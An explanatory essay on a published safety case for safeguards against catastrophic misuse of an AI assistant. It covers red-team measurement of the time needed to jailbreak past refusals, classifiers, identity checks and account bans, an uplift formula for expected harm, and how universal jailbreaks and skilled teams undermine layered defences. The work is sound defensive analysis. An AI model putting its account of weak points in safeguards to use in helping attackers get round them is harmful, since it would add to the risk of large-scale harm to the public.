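A claim about 40 hours of effort does not show whether 40 hours is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to find out. Its example is a developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help somebody cause large-scale harm. The developer adds refusal training, classifiers for prompts and answers, identity checks, account bans and daily repairs for newly found jailbreaks, then tries to show that the safeguarded assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year.

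Experts choose a route to harm and write a representative set of requests that someone following it would make. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer these requests, in any order. For each red-teamer, the developer tracks how many requests the assistant has answered over time, giving partial credit for partly useful answers.

The developer tests account bans separately, because real bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers' search for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. Another team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines and extrapolates the results to estimate E(r), the total time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for r requests.

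The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Expected annual harm is:

R = a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time the people making the attempts are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, or the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for an unsafeguarded one, apparently a misprint.)

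The safeguards enter the model as a delay. If a person makes Q requests per day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards, and:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

The person eventually reaches the same chance of success, but needs E(r) more days to do so.

In an invented example, 100 people attempt an attack each year. With an unsafeguarded assistant, each has a 10% chance of success after 60 days of work and no chance before that. If 20 of them would work for 60 days, two attacks succeed per year on average. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days and only five people would work for 100 days, the average falls to 0.5. If 0.1 attacks per year would have succeeded without any assistant, the safeguards reduce the assistant's uplift from 1.9 attacks per year to 0.4.

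The calculation does not assume that the classifiers and refusals fail independently, because the red-teamers attack them together. It combines a measurement of effort with a forecast of how much effort people will make. Littlewood and colleagues separated the two in 1993.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative:

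- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly over time.
- The attempts are independent.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Safeguards do not change which requests people make or their order.
- People aim for a fixed number of answered requests per day and gain nothing from more.

A published jailbreak strains these assumptions most, because it can cut E(r) for everybody at once. In the invented example, if it cuts the delay from 40 days to almost nothing, the uplift returns to about 1.9 attacks per year, even though the model and its classifiers are unchanged. Dependence between attempts would not by itself change the expected harm, because expected values add whether or not events are independent.

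In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer keeps a red team searching for jailbreaks after release, and the team may look for them on social media and buy them on black markets. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation of a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices still need time to carry out an attack, so a one-month response is fast enough. However, the one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the three-month estimate depends on invented parameters. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt an attack, although publicity about it could easily do so.

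The developer's choice of attacker affects almost every part of the calculation. The safety case covers "novices", people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It leaves out professional groups because experts judged, from tests of the model's capabilities, that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along the chosen route. If that judgement is wrong, the safety case omits a serious risk, even if its measurements of novice risk are accurate.

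Experts also estimate how many novices will try and how long they will persist. The red team stands in for those novices, so Clymer and colleagues require its members to be more competent on average, to have at least as many resources, and to be well paid for success. Comparing averages does not rule out an unusually able novice. To cover a group with $3 million, the developer would need a different red team, new values for a and f(t), and probably different requests.

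Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that too many conservative choices can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The method works best for harms that take weeks of interaction. It is much harder to justify when a few answers are enough to cause harm, or when an attacker can act within days, because the developer may have no time to respond.

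### Where claims about diversity are strongest

Few people who ask a chatbot for something harmful are likely to search long for a jailbreak. Many probably ask plainly and give up after a refusal, or copy an old prompt. A fixed profile can describe these users reasonably well, and layers that are useless against a skilled attacker can stop them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle probe would score a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 93% of the time. It failed against their genetic search because the search adjusted its prompts to score in the same range as harmless ones, which somebody typing a plain request doesn't do.

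The diversity models fit accidental failures even better. A person who asks in good faith about combining medicines is not looking for a question that both the model and the classifier mishandle. The questions people ask may change with the season or the news, but not in response to safeguard failures, so the developer can measure the joint failure rate and measure it again as the traffic changes. If each failure does a similar, modest amount of harm, halving the rate halves the total harm.

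A second layer can also help against a determined attacker by delaying them. Suppose a provider needs 30 days to notice an attacker and close their accounts. If one layer takes 20 days to defeat and two take 60, the second layer prevents the attack, even though the attacker would eventually have got past both. This works only if the failed attempts leave signs that the provider notices. Infosecurity Magazine reports, for example, that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity when monitoring its own models.

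These arguments are good reasons to use diverse layers against accidental harmful advice, casual misuse, harassment and small frauds. Such harms add up over many incidents, so the average failure rate is a sensible measure. A provider can fail to stop its most skilled attacker and still prevent most of the damage from these harms.

Catastrophic misuse is different because one success could cause more harm than all the ordinary failures together. As another invented example, suppose 1,000 careless people want to build a weapon, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding with the assistant's full help. A single skilled team has a 10% chance. On average, they would cause 0.11 successful attacks. A stack that stops 99% of the careless people but only delays the team would stop almost 99% of the attackers, but the expected number of successful attacks would fall only to about 0.10, a reduction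 of 9%.

The risk the assistant adds through the skilled team depends on how much it helps them. If the team's chance of success would have been 10% anyway, the assistant adds nothing to that risk, and the safeguards have only the careless people to stop. Clymer and colleagues rely on a judgement of this kind when they limit their safety case to novices. If the assistant instead raises the team's chance from 1% to 10%, it accounts for nine of those ten percentage points, and stopping 99% of the careless people removes none of them. Deciding which case applies requires tests of how much the model helps skilled people, and a developer must repeat those tests as its models improve.
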